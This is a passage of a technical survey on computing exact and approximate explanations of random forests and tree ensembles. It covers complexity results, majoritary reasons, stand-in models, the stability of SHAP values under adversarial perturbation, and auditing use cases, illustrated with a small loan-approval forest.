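Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but not on forests. Each network had five input features and 300 internal units, whereas earlier exact methods could explain networks with only a few tens of units. The searches took longer at a limit of 0.1 than at 0.05 because they had more space to cover.

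The attacks on forests by Cascioli and colleagues are close to the same idea, since they also hold most features fixed. If their pruned search finishes without finding an adversarial example, then the fixed features guarantee the prediction within the permitted change, although the set of fixed features is probably far from minimal. If the search succeeds, the free features contain a contrastive explanation for that record. A feature list that passes their test therefore contains a contrastive explanation for most of the records whose predictions an attacker could flip. This is global information about the forest, but much less than a complete set of counterexamples.

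### Exact explanations of random forests

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes these dualities as critical to computing exact local explanations for tree ensembles and other models. In a single decision tree, one pass through the leaves finds every contrastive explanation, because each leaf with a different prediction shows which features would have to change to reach it. In a forest, the pass would have to cover combinations of leaves. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that listing all the abductive explanations is typically infeasible even for one tree.

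Izza and Marques-Silva prove that recognising an abductive explanation of a forest is D<sup>P</sup>-complete. They start from a logical formula with $n$ terms joined by "or", such as "($x_0$ and $x_1$) or ($x_1$ and not $x_2$)". Computer scientists already knew that recognising a minimal set of values that guarantees such a formula is true is D<sup>P</sup>-complete. Izza and Marques-Silva build one tree per term, which votes yes exactly when its term is true, and add $n - 1$ trees that always vote yes. A majority of these $2n - 1$ trees is $n$ votes, so the forest predicts yes exactly when at least one term is true. An abductive explanation of a yes prediction is therefore also a minimal set of values that guarantees the formula is true.

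Izza and Marques-Silva first tried a solver that used arithmetic, which performed about as well as earlier methods for boosted trees. The large gains came from switching to only true-or-false variables. When there are many classes, they let the solver choose which rival to compare with the predicted class, rather than comparing votes with every rival separately. This takes only two vote-counting constraints, however many classes there are. Two are needed because a tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed order.

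Izza and Marques-Silva compared the solver's speed with that of Anchor, a popular method that looks for explanations by sampling and doesn't guarantee that they are correct. The solver was faster on 8,438 of 8,746 inputs, and Anchor took 14 times as long on average. The advantage was smaller on a data set of letters with 26 classes, where the solver was faster on 70 per cent of inputs and averaged 1.61 seconds to Anchor's 2.48. These results from 2021 suggest that an exact explanation need not take longer than an approximate one. But the trees were shallow, and no data set had more than 64 features. The researchers also had to modify scikit-learn so that its forests counted votes, so the times don't apply directly to forests that average class shares.

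### Majoritary reasons

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses majoritary reasons, which give a stronger guarantee than abductive explanations and are easier to check. A majoritary reason is a minimal set of feature values for which the same majority of trees always votes for the prediction. An abductive explanation also requires a majority for every input, but different trees may form it for different inputs.

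Their example is a forest of three trees that recognises Cattleya orchids by four features. For a plant that has all four, fragrant flowers and a sympodial growth habit (spreading sideways through new shoots) are enough to guarantee the answer. Tree 2 then always votes yes, and the second vote comes from tree 1 or tree 3, depending on the plant's leaves and the size of its flowers. No two particular trees are certain to vote yes, so this pair of features isn't a majoritary reason. Every majoritary reason for this plant has three features. The example contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that every abductive explanation is a majoritary reason.

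The algorithm for finding a majoritary reason needs no solver. It again drops feature values one at a time, but it checks each tree separately to see which leaves are still reachable. For B, trees 1 and 3 are still certain to output a refusal after debt is dropped, so the algorithm leaves debt out. It keeps income because dropping that too would leave no tree's output certain. The running time is proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest.

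Majoritary reasons are faster to compute than abductive explanations, but they can include unnecessary features. Audemard and colleagues prove that for forests with at least three trees, majoritary reasons can be longer than abductive explanations by any number of features. In their experiments on 15 data sets, however, majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter, probably because for each input they tried 50 random orders for dropping features and kept the shortest majoritary reason, but computed only one abductive explanation. Every majoritary reason guarantees the forest's prediction, so it contains an abductive explanation that is at least as short.

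Finding the shortest explanation is much harder. With a limit of ten minutes per input, Audemard and colleagues found the shortest abductive explanation for only ten inputs, all from one data set. The shortest majoritary reason was practical to compute for a forest of 25 trees that predicts whether students find jobs, but not for one of 85 trees that separates handwritten 4s from 9s. For the digits, they stopped the search early and used the best reason found. Even after ten seconds of searching, that reason was significantly shorter than the abductive explanation they had computed. The explanations for the digits still contained well over 200 conditions each, too many for a person to read as a list.

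## What is given up by choosing a global or a local explanation?

An exact explanation of a whole forest is usually much longer than an exact explanation of one prediction, so keeping a global explanation short means accepting errors on some inputs. A local explanation can more easily be both short and exact, but a slight change to the record can require a different one.

### How large an exact description can get

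Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, divide the inputs to a forest into cells. The thresholds for each feature cut its range into intervals, and one interval per feature makes a cell. As with the boxes, the forest gives the same answer throughout a cell. A feature with $k_i$ thresholds has $k_i + 1$ intervals, so the number of cells is

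$$\prod_i (k_i + 1).$$

The loan forest has two thresholds each for income and debt, which makes nine cells. A forest with 20 features and 50 thresholds for each has $51^{20}$ cells, or about $1.4 \times 10^{34}$. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would need more than $10^{17}$ years to check them all.

The number of cells is an upper limit on the size of the description, because neighbouring cells often share an answer. The loan forest's nine cells reduce to two approval rules. But finding out how far a larger forest's cells reduce can be very hard. Potyka and colleagues prove that deciding whether a forest's vote can end in a tie is already NP-complete, even if all features are yes-or-no and no tree has more than four leaves.

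The forest itself is also a compact description that is always exact. Potyka and colleagues rewrite it as a graph of arguments, with one argument for each interval, leaf and class. Intervals of the same feature attack one another, since an applicant can have only one income. An interval also attacks every leaf it rules out, and each leaf supports its own class and attacks the other classes. For applicant A, the accepted interval arguments are "income above 40, up to 50" and "debt above 20, up to 30". These rule out all but three leaves. Two of those support refusal and one supports approval, so refusal is accepted.

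Except for ties, the consistent ways of accepting or rejecting every argument provably match the forest's possible decisions exactly. The graph is also quick to build. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each, two classes and the thresholds above needs only 4,222 arguments.

The graph is small because it leaves the reader to work out which combinations of intervals lead to refusal. Potyka and colleagues use an approximate algorithm for this because exact answers take too long to compute. Unlike a ranking of features, the graph can represent joint effects, such as two drugs that are dangerous only together. It can also represent effects that change direction, as when gaining weight is healthy for an underweight person but not for an overweight one.

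### What a simpler stand-in loses

Another option is to replace the forest with a simpler model that behaves much like it. Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Forest Explanation*, do this for an outside party, such as a certification authority, that has the forest but not the data used to train it. Their method, GEF, fits a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature:

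$$\hat{y} = \alpha + \sum_j s_j(x_j).$$

It works as follows:

1. Rank the features by how much their comparisons reduced the forest's error in training, which most software libraries record, and keep the top few.
2. For each of these features, take the midpoints between neighbouring thresholds and one value beyond each end. (Other versions use fewer values when there are many thresholds.)
3. Combine these values at random to create artificial records, and run them through the forest.
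4. Fit smooth curves to the forest's answers.

For the loan forest, step 2 gives incomes of 39.5, 45 and 50.5 and debts of 19.5, 25 and 30.5, which puts one combination in each cell. If all nine occur equally often, the best additive fit before any smoothing gives these scores, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0:

| | Debt at most 20 | Debt above 20, up to 30 | Debt above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
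| Income above 50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Income above 40, up to 50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Income at most 40 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the stand-in makes the same decision as the forest in every cell, but its $R^2$ is only 0.67 because its scores are often a third too high or too low. A claim about fidelity is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure used. Lucchese and colleagues describe GEF's fidelity as high on synthetic and real data.

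Additive models fail when the effect of one feature depends heavily on another. Suppose a forest flags patients who take exactly one of two drugs. If all four combinations are equally common, each drug makes no difference on average, so both curves are flat and the additive model gives every patient 0.5. GEF can fix this by adding a joint term for the pair of features. But 20 features form 190 pairs, and a model with that many terms is no longer easy to read.

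A single decision tree can also stand in for a forest. A tree with no comparisons, which refuses everyone, agrees with the loan forest in six of the nine cells. One comparison raises this to seven and two raise it to eight, but perfect agreement takes four because all four thresholds matter. One of the best trees with two comparisons approves anyone with an income above 50 and a debt of at most 30. Under this tree, only a higher income can help applicant A, although cutting debt by 4 is enough for the forest to approve the loan.

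That tree is wrong only about people with an income between 40 and 50 and a debt of at most 20. If a third of the lender's real applicants belong to this group, agreement falls from 89 per cent when counted by cells to 67 per cent when counted by people. GEF's artificial records raise the same problem, since they combine feature values however often the combinations occur in reality.

### When the global task is easier to compute

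*Local vs. Global Interpretability* shows that whether it takes more computation to explain a whole model or a single prediction depends on both the model and the question. The paper compares local and global versions of tasks about sufficient sets of features. A set is locally sufficient if holding its values fixed guarantees one record's prediction, and globally sufficient if this works for every record. A feature is redundant if no minimal sufficient set contains it, and necessary if every sufficient set does. The table shows which version of each task is harder, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

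| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient set | local | global | local |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | same | global | same |
| Check whether a feature is redundant | local | same | local |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | same | same | global |
| Count how often a set preserves the prediction | same | same | same |

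In a linear model, each feature adds a known amount to a record's score, so one can quickly pick the features that determine that record's prediction. A globally sufficient set has to determine the prediction for every possible record, including those whose scores are very close to the cut-off.

The local task is harder for trees because one prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, and finding the smallest may mean searching through them. There is only one minimal globally sufficient set, because the features shared by any two globally sufficient sets are also globally sufficient. To see why, suppose two applicants agree on the shared features, and a third has the first applicant's values on the first set and the second applicant's values on everything else. The third applicant matches the first on the first set and the second on the second set, so all three must get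 the same decision.

A single globally sufficient set is easier to find but often less informative. A feature belongs to it exactly when changing that feature alone flips the prediction for some input. Applicant A can get the loan by changing either income or debt, so the loan forest's set contains both, and the explanation shows only that both matter. In a forest with 30 features, one person whose decision would flip if only their postcode changed is enough to add postcode to the set, so the set can easily end up containing every feature.

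*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies local explanations of ensembles, which are models that combine several others. Finding the fewest features that must change to flip a prediction takes polynomial time for one decision tree but is NP-complete for an ensemble of trees. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient to determine the prediction becomes coNP-complete. Both tasks stay hard even if every tree in the ensemble is tiny.

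Limiting the number of trees makes most of the local tasks easier. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves each, these tasks take time that grows roughly as $m^k$, which is polynomial if $k$ is fixed. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. This helps with three trees, but 100 trees with 32 leaves each have about $10^{150}$ combinations of leaves, and a forest gets much of its accuracy from having many trees. These running times are for the worst case, however, and Izza and Marques-Silva's solver was usually fast in practice.

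The comparison changes again if "global" refers to a rule. Each of the loan forest's three refusal rules would count as a global explanation under the definition in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024). With this definition, finding the shortest explanation of a random forest is co-NP-hard for both local and global explanations, even when the trees are small. Such a rule also falls far short of describing the whole forest, since it leaves out everyone who doesn't fit it.

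### Settling for a guarantee on average

The global task becomes much easier if the guarantee only has to hold on average over a fixed data set. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) consider the probability that another record with the same values on a set of features gets the same prediction. The local version uses this probability for one record, and the global version averages it over all records. They prove that a minimal set for the global version can be found in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time. The local version remains NP-hard for tree ensembles and neural networks.

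Unlike the average, a local probability can fall when the set gets bigger. Suppose the data contain one applicant from each of the loan forest's nine cells, and we record only the intervals. The table compares the average with the result for an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 15, whom the forest refuses.

| Features held fixed | This applicant | Average over all nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.56 |
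| Debt | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Income | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Income and debt | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fixing this applicant's debt lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.33, because most people with so little debt get the loan. The average, by contrast, never falls when a feature is added to the set. One can therefore find a global explanation by starting with all the features and repeatedly removing the one that matters least, until any further removal would take the average below the required level. The same procedure can stop too early for a local explanation, because removing a feature can raise the probability.

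However, an average of 0.70 can include an individual value of 0.33, so this kind of global guarantee is weak for any one applicant. It also depends on recording values such as income in intervals. If no two people in the data have exactly the same income, fixing the exact income leaves each person to be compared only with themselves, and income alone appears to determine every decision.

### Explanations that move under attack

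The explanation for refusing applicant A a loan can change even when the decision doesn't. Relative to a reference income of 60 and debt of 10, A's income and debt each have a Shapley value of −0.5. If A's income falls from 45 to 40, the forest still refuses the loan, but the value for income becomes −1 and the value for debt becomes 0. A now needs a higher income to get the loan, whatever the debt.

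Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured such shifts in random forests and XGBoost models that detect phishing pages and attacks on computer networks. They changed each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations and recorded the drift $\bar{D}$, the average absolute change in the features' SHAP values. Their stability index is

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})} \, d\varepsilon,$$

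where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the permitted change. They used two attacks. ZOO estimates a gradient from small changes to the input, while Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help.

| Data set | Forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Forest, Square | XGBoost, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
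| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

Under ZOO, the forest scored higher on all four data sets, and in 16 of 20 repeat runs with different random seeds. Under Square Attack, it scored higher on only two data sets.

The low scores show that most of the drift occurs with small changes, but not how large the drift is. The index divides the drift by its own maximum, so a model whose explanations shift ten times as much can get the same score. Drift that rises steadily from zero gives 0.5, while drift that is near its maximum from the smallest change gives almost 0.

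XGBoost's drift under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021 was about ten times the forest's, which Rajhans and Khawarey take as a sign that the index is misleading there. But they note that SHAP values are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the forest. A small change in probability is at least four times as large in log-odds, and more than ten times as large once the probability is above about 0.89. The difference in units alone could explain the gap, so the study doesn't establish that forests have steadier explanations.

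A stable prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. On the phishing data, ZOO barely affected XGBoost's accuracy, yet the SHAP values changed. For intrusion detection, *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports a median overlap of 0.67 between XGBoost's top five features before and after a small change, which means that one of the five had been replaced. SHAP values for decision trees, random forests and XGBoost changed more for attacks than for harmless traffic, so explanations may be least stable for the records that matter most to an analyst.

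Changing a record can't alter a global explanation computed from the forest alone. Summaries that pool explanations of single predictions are less secure because they also depend on the data. In one test in *FMMO* (2026), a shift in the data left a random forest's top five features and their average SHAP values unchanged, but in another test the feature ranking changed considerably.

A local explanation can also be stable if it includes the region where it holds. A's refusal follows from "income at most 50 and debt above 20", and this remains true after the income falls to 40, although a shorter explanation then exists.

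### Guarantees for one record and for every input

An exact search can guarantee that A would still be refused after any change within a certain distance, but that guarantee doesn't apply to someone with an income of 49.9 and a debt of 25, who is a tiny raise away from approval. Testing a hundred records this way gives a better picture of the forest, but still covers only those records and their surroundings.

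No useful forest can guarantee for every input that a tiny change will leave its prediction the same. If a forest gives two different predictions, there is a boundary between them, and a tiny change can flip the prediction for inputs right beside it. A global guarantee therefore has to be weaker. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) measures how widely a property holds, instead of only checking whether it always holds, and takes the model's confidence into account. Its method, BoxQTE, uses the boxes into which the ensemble divides the input space. Earlier methods could measure fairness this way only for neural networks.

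The loan forest is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose incomes between 30 and 60 and debts between 10 and 40 are all equally likely, and each may change by up to 1. The decision can then flip in a strip on either side of the approval boundary, and the two strips cover 8.9 per cent of applicants. The share of decisions that can flip is 15.4 per cent when the trees disagree, but only 0.75 per cent when they are unanimous.

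Even a unanimous vote does not guarantee that a decision will survive a small change in the input. All three trees predict refusal for an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20.01, but trees 2 and 3 both switch to approval if the income is slightly higher and the debt is 20. The percentages also depend on who applies, because a lender whose applicants mostly have incomes near 50 would see far more decisions flip.

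### Which kind suits whom

An auditor usually has to answer a question about the whole forest, such as whether it ever treats two people differently only because of their sex. A ranking that puts sex last doesn't settle this, and neither does a stand-in with high fidelity. To find out whether sex is globally redundant, the auditor has to search for two inputs that differ only in sex and get different decisions. One such pair disproves the lender's claim, but confirming it requires a search that covers all inputs. GEF's curves can help an auditor decide which questions to ask, especially without access to the training data. Even if sex is proved redundant, the forest may still use another feature as a substitute for it.

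A security analyst who investigates an alert needs a local explanation, because the alert concerns one event. Since an attacker may have shaped that event, it makes sense to also compute SHAP values for a few slightly changed copies and distrust features that appear in only some of the explanations. Choosing or strengthening a detector is a global task, and the result depends heavily on the attack used in testing. On the phishing data, Rajhans and Khawarey found that XGBoost's accuracy, averaged over the range of permitted changes, was 0.980 under ZOO but only 0.362 under Square Attack. An analyst who relied on ZOO would have chosen XGBoost over the random forest, which scored 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack.

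An exact local explanation serves a refused applicant best, ideally with several possible changes and some margin in case the model is retrained. GEF's income curve would wrongly suggest to B that a higher income could be enough. But if the complete rule is as short as the loan forest's, the lender could give it to every applicant. A and B could then each work out what they need to change, and check again whenever their income or debt changed.
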